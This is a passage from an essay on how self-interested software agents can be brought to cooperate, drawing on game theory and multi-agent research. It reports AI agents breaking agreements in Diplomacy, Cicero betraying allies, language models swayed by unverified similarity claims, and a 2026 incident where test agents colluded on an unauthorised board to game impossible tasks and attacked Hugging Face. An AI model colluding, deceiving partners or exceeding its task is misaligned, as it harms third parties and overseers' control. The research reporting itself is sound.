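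Sen doubts that any scheme without payments would work in a fully open system, where agents come and go and may meet only once. The experiments also make liars easy to recognise, because selfish couriers never help anyone and Sen assumes that helpful couriers tell the truth. A cleverer liar could do a few small favours to make its opinions count, but Sen did not test the remedy against such liars.

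### Turning one exchange into many

Two agents that will never meet again can still create a series of dealings by handing over their results in pieces. Sandholm and Lesser (1995) analysed this method in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*. In *eMediator*, a description of an online trading server, Sandholm explains why the method might be needed. A shopping agent can vanish by ending its own process, and a lawsuit is useless if nobody knows whom the agent worked for. Escrow companies, which hold a payment until the goods arrive, at the time charged about 5 per cent of the price. Exchange in pieces avoids the fee, and it suits information because information is easy to divide.

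Suppose A and B each divide their finished results into ten equal pieces and exchange one pair at a time, stopping for good if either withholds a piece. Each piece an agent receives saves it 0.4 of computing. Assume for now that the prize in the race depends on the size of the lead, so that an agent gains 0.3 by being one piece ahead and its partner loses 0.3. An agent that withholds a piece gains 0.3 but forfeits 0.4 for every pair still to come, which totals 3.6 at the first piece and 0.4 at the ninth. Neither agent therefore wants to withhold any of the first nine pieces if it expects the rest of the exchange to go ahead.

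But nothing comes after the tenth piece. A ends with 6.3 if it withholds that piece and 6 if it reveals it, and B faces the same choice, so both withhold. Both can foresee this, so an agent that withholds the ninth piece gains 0.3 and loses nothing, because the tenth piece would not have arrived anyway. The same argument applies to the eighth piece and to each one before it, so the agents exchange nothing. This reasoning from the last step to the first is called backward induction.

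In *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, Despotovic and Aberer describe the same difficulty in sales. A seller delivers goods in instalments, and the buyer pays in instalments. Neither wants to leave early as long as the payment still due is at least the seller's cost of providing the remaining goods and at most their value to the buyer. But if the buyer still owes money after the last delivery, it can leave without paying, and if it pays in full before that delivery, the seller can keep the last item.

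Dividing the exchange still helps, because the agents then need much less outside pressure. If they swap whole results, the loss from a damaged reputation must exceed 3 to deter an agent from withholding. With ten pieces the loss must exceed 0.3, and with a hundred it must exceed 0.03. Once an agent has a reason to hand over the last piece, it has a reason to hand over all the others. Both sides therefore tell Sandholm's server how much gain they would give up to protect their reputations, and the server then looks for a safe sequence of deliveries.

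Despotovic and Aberer let agents take some risks instead. If a seller expects to gain 6 from a sale but would settle for 5, and thinks the buyer is 90 per cent likely to be honest, it can risk an item that costs it up to (6 − 5)/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Splitting the exchange into pieces offers less protection if the agents cannot divide the prize. If a lead of one piece wins the whole race, an agent gets 9 by withholding only the last piece, the same as by withholding everything, so it would do better to stop at the third piece than to complete the exchange. The agent that never receives the last piece still loses less than if it had received nothing, ending with 10 − 4.4 − 3 = 2.6 instead of −1.

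Yang and Kandasamy (2026) study swaps of this kind, in which the goods are free to copy and each agent loses when a competitor obtains one. They have a central planner run the exchange. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* also considers a third party that becomes involved only if an exchange fails.

### A known last round and a small doubt

Backward induction applies to whole swaps too. If A and B know they will make exactly ten swaps, and it is common knowledge that both are selfish, they withhold every time and each end with 20 instead of 60. The condition that w be at least 3/7 avoids this problem because it assumes the agents never know which round is the last.

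Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's best-known simulation because Axelrod had restricted the available strategies so that there was no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's new simulations without this restriction, cooperation could flourish for long periods, but exploiters eventually wiped it out.

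Yet people who play a known number of rounds often cooperate. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suggested that this may be because the players are uncertain about each other's options, motivation or behaviour. In their main model, one player is known to be selfish. The other is probably selfish too, but there is a small chance that it can play only tit for tat. This chance, the payoffs and the number of rounds are common knowledge.

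In the running example, suppose B is known to be selfish and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A is a tit-for-tat program. Suppose first that A, if selfish, would withhold from the start. B could withhold throughout, or it could test A by revealing until A withholds. If A is selfish, B loses 3 by testing. If A plays tit for tat, B gains 4N − 7 over N swaps, because it gets 6 each time instead of 9 once and 2 thereafter. Given the 1 per cent chance of tit for tat, the test is worthwhile if there are more than 76 swaps.

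But then a selfish A should not withhold from the start. If only a tit-for-tat program would reveal in the first swap, a selfish A could pass for one by revealing, and B would keep sharing until near the end. A would get 6 for almost every swap, far better than 9 once and 2 thereafter, so it imitates tit for tat. B may suspect this, but it also gets 6 per swap while the imitation lasts. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993), a textbook chapter, notes that the few real tit-for-tat players matter mainly because others copy them.

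If A is selfish, it stops imitating tit for tat towards the end. With two swaps left, it has no use for a good reputation, because B will withhold in the last swap whatever A does. B now reveals only if it thinks there is at least a 3/7 chance that A really plays tit for tat, because revealing lowers B's payoff by 3 immediately and raises it by 7 in the last swap if A copies it. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough series, the players therefore cooperate almost all the time.

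This is a serious problem for the claim that agents must know each other's motives before they can rationally cooperate. In this example, two selfish agents share for most of a long series of dealings, although B does not know whether A is selfish. If A's selfishness became common knowledge, backward induction would apply again and they would share nothing.

Motives still matter, however, because B reveals only if it has certain kinds of doubt about A. If B suspected that A would reveal no matter what, B would withhold every time. Suspecting that A is a conditional cooperator of the kind described earlier does not help either if B is known to be selfish. B will certainly withhold in the last swap, so even a conditional cooperator will withhold then, and by backward induction both will withhold in every earlier swap.

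Uncertainty about whether agents are conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation if each agent is unsure about the other. Suppose two agents make two swaps, and each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to be a conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperators can reveal both times, because 80 per cent is above the 75 per cent they need. A selfish agent does best to reveal in the first swap and withhold in the second. It can expect 6 + (0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 2) = 13.6, whereas withholding from the start would bring 9 + 2 = 11.

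The result from Kreps and colleagues also doesn't help with a single swap. Their agents still need a great deal of common knowledge about the game and about how uncertain they are of each other's motives, though they don't need to know what those motives actually are.

Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether players could build a reputation and how likely players thought their opponents were to be irrational or altruistic. The players' responses strongly supported the theory's predictions.

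Uncertainty about when the game ends can also sustain cooperation. *Cooperation In Repeated Games When The Number Of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* (Neyman, 1999) shows that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. *Distributed Games* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1999) gets software agents to cooperate when they play in several places on a network. Each owner sends one agent to each place, and the games happen in a random order. An agent cooperates unless it has received an alarm, and it broadcasts an alarm if its partner defects. While everyone cooperates, no agent knows how many games are left.

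With the payoffs of the running example, three places are enough. If one of an owner's three agents withholds, the owner gets a total of 13, 17 or 21, depending on whether that agent plays first, second or last. That averages 17, less than the 18 the owner gets if all three reveal. A fixed number of rounds is therefore less of an obstacle than backward induction suggests if the agents are slightly unsure about the end or about each other, though the last few swaps remain the most dangerous.

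### Crashes, new names and larger stakes

An agent's record may be misleading. Suppose each agent's delivery fails by accident 2 per cent of the time, and its partner cannot tell an accident from a breach. With w = 0.9, a series of swaps would be worth 60 to each agent if no delivery failed. If the agents punish every failure permanently, the series is worth only 49, because the first accident ends the swaps. Tit for tat also does badly. After one accident, the two agents take turns retaliating, and a second accident while they are retaliating leaves both withholding permanently.

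A milder rule works better. After any failure, both agents withhold for one round and then start again. Each agent loses 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from the pause, more than the 3 it would gain from a deliberate breach, and the series is now worth 58 despite the accidents. A longer pause is needed to deter an agent that gives the next round a weight below 0.75. Sen similarly argues against permanently shunning an agent that refuses to help, since it may just have been busy.

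New identities are harder to deal with, because partners can punish only an agent they recognise. If an agent can withhold, discard its name and return as a trusted stranger, it gets 9 from each new partner instead of 6. Partners could refuse to share with any stranger for one round, so that an agent also loses 3.6 by changing its name when w is 0.9. But honest newcomers would have to go through the same trial round, and if agents typically meet only twice before moving on, this wastes half of what they could gain by sharing.

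When agents can create new identities freely, they can also corrupt other agents' opinions more easily. In Sen's experiments, colluding liars took control once they exceeded about a fifth of the population. A single owner could register that many agents on a network where names are free.

The stakes may also rise suddenly. With w = 0.9, the later swaps are worth 4 × 0.9/0.1 = 36 more to an agent if its partner keeps sharing. If finishing first in one swap is worth more than 36, a selfish agent does better to withhold and accept permanent punishment. Its partner could not learn this from a hundred fair swaps with a prize of 3, because a patient selfish agent would have the same record as one that would stay honest however large the prize. If both agents know about the large prize in advance, they can agree not to share in that round and resume afterwards. The danger is greatest when only one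 of them knows how much is at stake, and that is also when knowing a partner's motives as well as its record would help most.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) uses the game to study agents that break agreements.

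The researchers began with binding agreements about which moves the players would make. Agents that could negotiate such agreements outperformed agents that could not. The researchers then made the agreements non-binding and added agents that broke them. The more sophisticated of these agents agreed to a deal, then chose its best move assuming its partner would keep the deal. It easily outperformed the honest negotiators.

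The researchers gave honest agents two ways to respond to cheating. Some stopped communicating with any player that had broken an agreement with them. Others retaliated for the rest of the game by choosing moves that would hurt the offender. Both responses reduced the advantage of cheating, and retaliation reduced it more.

Finally, the researchers trained a deviator to choose when to break agreements with agents that held grudges. It kept more than 99.7 per cent of its agreements. It occasionally broke one late in the game, when the gain was large and the victim could do little in return, and this still gave it a slight advantage.

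These results support the idea that punishment can make an agent with no scruples behave honestly almost all the time. The remaining breaches came close to the end and when the stakes were high, as the theory would predict. But the figure of 99.7 per cent counts all agreements equally, and one betrayal at a decisive moment may matter more than hundreds of kept promises. Diplomacy also makes punishment unusually easy, because every move is public and players cannot change their identities during a game. In other settings, an agent can try to hide a breach, for example by withholding a computed result and claiming that its program crashed.

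Meta's program Cicero, also published in 2022, played Diplomacy with people and negotiated in ordinary language. Its developers had tried to make it honest, but *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) collects examples in which it betrayed its allies. In later research, Zhu and colleagues prevented their trained agents from breaking a joint commitment, while others have tested whether language-model agents cooperate when they meet repeatedly or can see one another's reputations.

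## The view that agents should share a goal or a design

Fines and the prospect of future dealings mean an agent would lose too much by defecting, but they don't remove its wish to defect. Designers could instead try to remove that wish by giving agents a common goal or design. Agents with a common goal gain nothing by getting ahead of one another, and agents with a common design may each expect the other to choose as they do.

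### What holds a team together

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, ask what makes two drivers a convoy. In their example, driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Each driver intends to do its part as long as the other does, and believes that the other intends the same.

This is not enough. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it must give up leading, and nothing in the agreement stops it from speeding away. If B recognises the road, it can pull over without telling A. Even if neither happens, B may see A make a turn, wrongly conclude that A has given up, and make other plans. The convoy can break up even though both drivers mean well. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by signs and rules but do nothing together.

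Levesque and his co-authors propose a joint persistent goal as the remedy. A single agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something is not yet true and keeps wanting it to become true until it believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. The definition for a pair of agents has to allow for one of them privately discovering that the goal is impossible. That agent can't go on wanting the goal, even though its partner doesn't know yet, so the definition can't treat the pair like a single agent and require both to want the goal until they agree that it is achieved or impossible.

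Agents A and B therefore have a joint persistent goal p, which they hold for some reason q, if they meet three conditions:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p at least as a weak goal.

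Mutual belief has the same endless structure as common knowledge, but it may be false. An agent has p as a weak goal if it still wants p, or if it believes that p is achieved or impossible and wants both agents to mutually believe this. A version in the computer scientist Peter Stone's lecture slides also covers an agent that believes p has become irrelevant and wants the team to know.

An agent's duty to tell its partner follows from the third condition. Levesque and colleagues prove that when an agent privately learns that the goal p has been achieved or is impossible, its commitment to p is replaced by a commitment to making this mutually believed. They also show that an agent can't drop the goal merely because it suspects that its partner has.

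The proofs assume that the agents can always eventually reach the right mutual belief, which rules out a broken connection. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, also dispute that joint behaviour requires common belief.

### When an agent drops out

Suppose A and B share the computation as a team instead of racing. Each calculation takes four hours, with a loss of 1 point an hour, and one result is worthless without the other. After an hour, B discovers that its input data are damaged beyond repair, so neither agent can obtain the second result.

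Without a duty to tell A, B stops after losing 1 point. A works for three more hours, finishes its half and waits for a swap that never comes. It may conclude that B has cheated and start on B's calculation, losing another point before it finds the damaged data. In that case, they lose 6 points together. If B has a duty to tell A, it loses perhaps another 0.1 by sending a message, but A stops after the first hour and their combined loss is 2.1.

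The duty helps even when nothing goes wrong. As long as A hears nothing, it can assume B is still working, so it doesn't need to keep checking or start on B's half as a precaution.

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists such failures among programs that simulated helicopter pilots in military exercises in 1995 and 1996. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for a report from its scout, which had crashed into a hillside. Tambe's team had tried to fix such failures one at a time, but new ones kept appearing as the missions became more complex.

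Tambe then gave the agents STEAM, a general model of teamwork based on joint intentions. A duty to inform teammates would have prevented the commander from leaving silently, but a crashed scout can't send a message, so STEAM agents also monitor one another and reassign the role of a member that fails. Because sending messages uses resources and carries risks, the agents weigh these against the danger of acting at cross purposes.

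Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions* (1993), separates commitments from conventions, which the joint persistent goal combines. A commitment is a pledge to follow a particular course of action, and a convention is a way of monitoring commitments as circumstances change. He argues that all coordination between agents rests on these two. In his terms, the damaged data leave B's commitment without a purpose, and the convention determines what B does next. Agents with the same commitments can have different conventions. For instance, if each agent had to report every hour, its partner would notice a crash too, but the agents would send more messages.

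Jennings had a practical reason to care about conventions. In *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems*, he recalls applying a general cooperation program to two industrial problems. The agents cooperated usefully until something unexpected happened, so he built a new model based on joint intentions.

### Why a self-interested agent would join

The theory defines a team, but it doesn't explain why a self-interested agent would join one or stay in it. Suppose A and B race again, and after an hour B finds that someone has already published both results. If B tells A, both copy the results, finish together and end with 10 − 1 = 9. If B keeps quiet, it also wins the race and ends with 12, while A computes both results and ends with −1. B gains 3 by keeping quiet, the same as it would by withholding a result at the swap. So a selfish agent has as much reason to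 break the duty to tell as any other part of the agreement.

Levesque and his co-authors discuss why joint commitment is rational. An agent can keep working despite its doubts because it knows that its partner will tell it if the work becomes pointless. If agents quit at the first suspicion, the project would collapse and leave both worse off, a situation they compare to the prisoner's dilemma.

These are good reasons for an agent that already wants the team to succeed, but not for a selfish agent, which can agree that mutual defection is bad for both and still gain by defecting. Levesque and colleagues concede that suspicion at any level destroys a joint commitment and that their account offers no way to detect a deceiver. They do specify precisely what an agent needs to recognise in its partner.

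A stronger reply is that the designers, rather than the agents, can decide whether there is a team. If the designers give each agent the sum of both payoffs in the running example, each gets 12 when both reveal, 8 when only one does and 4 when neither does. Each agent then gets 4 more by revealing, whatever its partner does, because one agent's gain from winning the race cancels the other's loss.

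The agents don't have to share the goal completely. An agent that withholds gains 3 points and its partner loses 7, so an agent will reveal if it values its partner's points at more than 3/7 of its own. Agents that care about each other this much no longer need fines, future dealings or any knowledge of each other's motives.

A shared goal works well for a warehouse whose owner programs every robot. Between firms, it again relies on the assumption that agents are benevolent, which creates a risk of exploitation. If A wants to maximise the total and B is selfish, A reveals and B withholds, so A gets −1 and B gets 9. A prefers this to mutual withholding because the total is 8 rather than 4, but A's owner has lost 3 points by giving it that goal. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to build the agent that maximises the total.

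Separate owners can still penalize agents for leaving a team. *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents* (2001) tests agents that adjust how firmly they commit to one another and the penalty for withdrawing. But these agents stay because of the penalty, so the solution depends on rules as well as a shared goal.

### When likeness counts as evidence

Agents with opposed interests may still run on the same language model. If A knows that B reasons as it does, A may treat its own choice as evidence of B's. Let c be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is.

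If A reveals, it expects

6c − 1(1 − c) = 7c − 1.

If A withholds, it expects

2c + 9(1 − c) = 9 − 7c.

Revealing is better if 7c − 1 > 9 − 7c, so c must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent. With c at 0.9, A expects 5.3 from revealing and 2.7 from withholding. A is still selfish and reveals only because it expects to gain more by doing so.

A needs to know how much more likely B is to reveal if A reveals than if A withholds. A loses 3 by revealing and gains 7 from getting B's result, so revealing is better for A only if this difference exceeds 3/7. The difference is exactly 3/7 when c is 5/7, because B then reveals with probability 5/7 if A reveals and 2/7 if A withholds. Estimating c from how often two agents have agreed in the past would be a mistake. Two programs that always withhold agree every time, but their record doesn't show what either would do if the other revealed.

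Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence in this way. Causal decision theorists object that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. On their view, A's decision to reveal may be evidence that B will reveal too, but it can't make B reveal, because B moves without seeing what A does. Withholding is still A's dominant choice, so a causal reasoner withholds whatever the value of c, even against an exact copy of itself.

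Defenders of the evidential view can point out that two similar agents get 6 each if they reason evidentially but only 2 each if they reason causally. Causal theorists can answer that the evidential agents do well only because each is lucky to have the partner it has, and that either could have got 9 by withholding. This answer is less convincing if both agents run the same decision procedure on the same input, because they then make the same choice, and an agent gets 9 only if it withholds while the other reveals.

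The dispute also matters less to a developer who writes one policy for both agents. The developer causes both choices, so even a causal reasoner would write a policy of revealing. But if the owners can each alter their own agent, they face the original dilemma again. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves avoid this problem, but they must be able to read their partner's code.

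### What language models do when told they are alike

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on such evidence. The models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which gave each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The researchers asked each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also told it that the other agent could see this figure. They sampled each decision ten times, so the intermediate cooperation rates are rough.

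For comparison, they also ran the game without mentioning similarity. Every model except the older GPT-4o then defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none at 0 per cent to full cooperation, which begins somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 per cent when the score is 80 per cent, then falls back to zero |
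| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

One sentence about similarity changed six of the nine models from consistent defection to consistent cooperation. The models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. Another language model classified their written reasoning and found that it cited personal gain in every setting and almost never showed concern for the total payoff. As the score rose, up to 96 per cent of the reasoning included the argument that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision.

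The models drew different conclusions from that argument. In one sample, with the score at 100 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that defection was dominant for both players, so both would recognise this and defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way, much as a causal decision theorist would.

With these payoffs, the calculation for the running example would favour cooperation only if c exceeded 3/4. But the models usually assumed that a partner that didn't mirror their choice would defect. On that assumption, cooperating is worth twice the similarity score and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50 per cent. (In the running example it would be 3/7.) When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10, this threshold fell to 20 and then 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate at scores between 10 and 30 per cent, which suggests that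 they were responding to the payoffs and not just to friendly wording.

Other controls were less reassuring. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt stated that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another experiment, the researchers told five of the models that the score measured agreement on random coin tosses or die rolls, which does not predict how a partner will behave. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, but even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent (DeepSeek about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent). When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Claude stopped cooperating, and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero.

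A selfish agent could exploit this by presenting a false score, but it might not even need to lie. At a score of 80 per cent, Gemini cooperates and GPT-5.4 mini defects, so if the two met, Gemini would get 0 and GPT-5.4 mini would get 3.

Kundu and colleagues also replaced the invented similarity scores with measured ones, based on how often five of the models gave the same answers to test questions. With scores from tests of moral choices or personality, the models earned about 1.7 points on average in the prisoner's dilemma. With scores from a difficult knowledge test, on which their answers differed widely, they averaged 1.02, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. But when each model read another's answers and explanations on the same knowledge test and judged the similarity itself, the models rated themselves far more alike than their answers were, and the average rose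 to 1.62.

Larger groups made cooperation harder. In a three-player game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates. If each of two partners has a 50 per cent chance of following an agent's lead, the chance that both do is 25 per cent.

### Unplanned cooperation among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents of common origin on a test of cybersecurity skills and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began to cooperate through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents that were already using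 the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An error in the test had given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete, and they shared the aim of finding a general way to get a passing score anyway.

Nobody had organised these agents as a team, but they soon divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. To avoid interfering with each other, the agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, which are conventions in Jennings's sense. They still duplicated work at times, and some of their joint projects broke down in conflict.

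Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances. METR also saw a number of cases in which agents crashed or ended their own runs while giving information to the others. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites this as collaboration that appeared individually irrational.

The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Agents that recruited volunteers often approached those with little budget left, and one told its target that it had no score left to lose. An agent that expects to fail gives up almost nothing by helping others. METR also does not describe any prize for beating the other agents. The situation is therefore more like the shared computation without the race, in which an agent loses nothing by revealing its result, than like a prisoner's dilemma.

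METR had access to the agents' written reasoning, which gives some evidence of their motives. The agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they believed the research would be useful to all of them, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher suggested that training may also have taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. They may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, too.

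The investigators couldn't decide between these explanations. Their inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't question the main model. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

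The incident also offers no comparison with agents of different origins. The 1,200 agents may have cooperated because they were alike, because they had the same goal, or because they gave up little by helping. To separate these causes, researchers would need to mix agents from different developers and set tasks in which one agent's success sets another back.

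## The view that agents must know each other's motives

Agents from different developers cannot count on having a common goal or design, but each can try to find out what the other wants. If A and B learn that they are both conditional cooperators, they can share their results without the threat of a fine, the prospect of meeting again or a common owner. On this view, knowing a partner's motives matters more than knowing its abilities or past behavior.

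### Why an agent acts as it does

Luck and d'Inverno build their account from objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object has attributes, such as a table's brown color, and abilities, such as holding things up. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even someone else's, so a table is an agent while a person uses it to support a computer. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals. For example, greed may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

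Luck and d'Inverno say that an agent "engages" anything it uses that has no motivations and so cannot refuse. In their library example, a reader asks a librarian to find a book. The librarian uses a terminal, which runs a program that searches a database. The librarian engages all three, but the reader has to win the librarian's cooperation.

Suppose a second reader wants the terminal, which only one person can use at a time. This reader could ask the librarian to give it up, take it by force, or let the librarian go first and either wait or look for an alternative. To choose, the reader needs to know how much the librarian would mind.

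Luck and d'Inverno express this with a function, satisfy, which takes a set of goals and returns a number for the effect that achieving them would have on an agent's motivations. Suppose agent x is using z for its goal g(x), and agent y wants z for its own goal g(y). Agent y can then reason as follows:

- If z, unlike the terminal, can serve both goals at once, and satisfy for x is higher with both achieved than with g(x) alone, x will be willing to share.
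- If satisfy for x is higher with g(y) than with g(x), x will hand z over. A friend may lend a book that she is reading because she wants to please the borrower and does not need it now.
- If satisfy for y is higher with g(y) than with g(x), y may take z by force.
- If satisfy for y is lower with g(y) than with g(x), y will give way.

The value for y includes any concern y has for x. Normally y loses something by upsetting x, but Luck and d'Inverno also allow for a malicious agent that enjoys x's failure. In the running example, the aversion worth 4 that makes an agent a conditional cooperator is an effect of this kind.

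In the library, the second reader may do best to approach another librarian, because the first librarian has little reason to give up the terminal for a stranger but would lose more by refusing a colleague. A complete list of who is using what would not show this. Luck and d'Inverno make the same criticism of dependence networks, which record each agent's goals, actions, resources and plans to work out who needs whom. An agent may help another out of friendship or because it has promised to, and the networks do not record these reasons.

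Luck and d'Inverno conclude that an agent must know what other agents are like and why they are that way, because this helps it deal with unforeseen circumstances. A colleague who is using her pencil may lend it if she is only doodling, but not if she has a deadline. However, agent y's calculation relies on its own model of x, and Luck and d'Inverno do not explain how y could check that model.

### Trust when motives are private

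Later work in the same tradition uses trust when agents cannot inspect each other's motivations. In *Supporting Cooperation Through Clans* (Griffiths, 2003), an agent estimates how likely another is to keep its commitments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimistic agents start with a high estimate and raise it more after a success, while pessimistic agents start with a low one and cut it more after a failure. Without new experience, the estimate drifts back to its starting value.

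*Annotating Cooperative Plans with Trusted Agents*, by Griffiths, Luck and d'Inverno, describes how an agent uses these estimates to choose partners. For each action in its plan, the agent picks the most trusted agent that has the necessary skill and rules out any agent below a minimum level of trust. This minimum falls as the goal becomes more important, because trying with a doubtful partner may be better than not trying. For a very important goal, the agent can ask several others to do the same action in case some refuse, but those who agree and are then not needed may trust it less in future.

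The agent must also decide when to ask for commitments, since motivations change with circumstances. It can ask as soon as it has chosen a plan, or wait until it is ready to act. Suppose B will reveal as long as its aversion to exploiting A stays above 3, and each hour the aversion has a 10 per cent chance of falling below that level for good. B is then 81 per cent likely to reveal after two hours and 73 per cent likely after three. If A needs to be 75 per cent sure, it can rely on a promise made two hours before the swap but not three.

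Griffiths and colleagues also consider how much a request for help should disclose. Few people enjoy proofreading, but a colleague may agree to do it to get a paper accepted, so a request should normally state the goal unless the helper would dislike it. For example, a robber who wants a law-abiding person who enjoys driving to be the getaway driver does better to ask for the drive without mentioning the robbery. Agents may therefore most need to know each other's motives when one of them has a reason to hide its own.

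Griffiths's "clans" are groups of agents that trust one another and have similar aims. An invitation to form one lists the goals the sender pursues most often. Griffiths admits that this gives away private information but thinks the benefits should justify it. Members acquire an additional motivation, kinship, which they satisfy by helping each other. But no member can tell whether kinship changes what the others do, so each judges the clan by how often cooperation with its members succeeds.

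Trust in this form is closer to a record of past behaviour than to knowledge of motives. Griffiths also warns that trust values are only comparative, so a value of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that the partner will keep its word. But an agent needs an actual probability for the shared computation.

### How sure a conditional cooperator must be

Let s be the probability that B reveals. If A is a conditional cooperator and reveals, it gets 6 if B reveals and −1 if B withholds, so it expects

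6s − (1 − s) = 7s − 1.

If A withholds, it gets 5 or 2, so it expects

5s + 2(1 − s) = 3s + 2.

Revealing is better if 7s − 1 > 3s + 2, that is, if s > 3/4, which is where the figure of 75 per cent comes from.

The threshold depends on how strongly A dislikes exploiting a fair partner. If the aversion is worth a instead of 4, A gets 9 − a by withholding from a partner that reveals, and by the same calculation s must exceed 3/a. An agent with an aversion of 6 needs to be only 50 per cent sure, and one with an aversion of 10 only 30 per cent.

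Now suppose that A and B meet as strangers in a population where 70 per cent of agents are conditional cooperators with an aversion of 4 and the rest are selfish. Selfish agents always withhold, so even if every other conditional cooperator revealed, the chance that B would reveal is only 70 per cent. A would then expect 3.9 from revealing and 4.1 from withholding. A therefore withholds, and so does every other conditional cooperator. In 49 per cent of pairs, both agents are conditional cooperators, and each gets 2 when it could have had 6.

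If 80 per cent of agents are conditional cooperators, they can all reveal to strangers. Each expects a payoff of 4.6, compared with 4.4 from withholding. So agents do not always need to know each other's individual motives. If willing partners are common enough, knowing how common they are is sufficient.

Agents must also agree on the chance of meeting an honest partner. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) points out that people in routine dealings tend to assume that both sides share the same estimate, and that the assumption is less safe when they come from different backgrounds. If A puts the share of conditional cooperators at 80 per cent and B puts it at 70, B will withhold. If A doesn't know B's estimate, A will reveal and end with a payoff of −1, although neither agent is selfish.

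### What knowledge of motives can achieve

Suppose the agents can recognise each other's motives perfectly, and each knows that the other can. A conditional cooperator that meets a selfish agent withholds and gets 2 instead of risking −1. When it meets another conditional cooperator, both can reveal, because each prefers 6 to 5 if the other reveals. Sharing is then an equilibrium no matter how rare conditional cooperators are in the population.

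But withholding is also an equilibrium, and some common rules for choosing under uncertainty favour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two such rules. One treats the partner's choices as equally likely when there is no evidence either way, so A would expect 2.5 from revealing and 3.5 from withholding. The other picks the action with the better worst case, which is also withholding, with a worst outcome of 2 compared with −1 for revealing. The encyclopedia notes that this much caution suits zero-sum games better than games in which a rational partner may be happy to see the other player do well.

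The agents can avoid this difficulty by swapping results in turn. If A knows that B is a conditional cooperator, A can hand over its result first. B then prefers to hand over its own, because it then gets 6 instead of 5, and A also gets 6. If A kept its result, B would keep its own too, and A would get only 2. B doesn't need to know anything about A's motives, because it can see what A has done.

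Going first can be worthwhile even when A is unsure about B. Let m be the probability that B is a conditional cooperator. A expects 7m − 1 from handing over its result and 2 from keeping it, so it should go first if m is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. In the population where 70 per cent are conditional cooperators, agents that choose simultaneously all withhold, but an agent that goes first expects 3.9. This applies even if A is selfish, because A can't get B's result any other way.

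Who acts first can therefore matter as much as what each agent knows. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reaches a similar conclusion about groups whose members have different motives. In one of its cases, the leader badly wants the group's work done but would rather leave it to the other party, which is willing to cooperate if the leader does. The leader cooperates first so that the other party will too.

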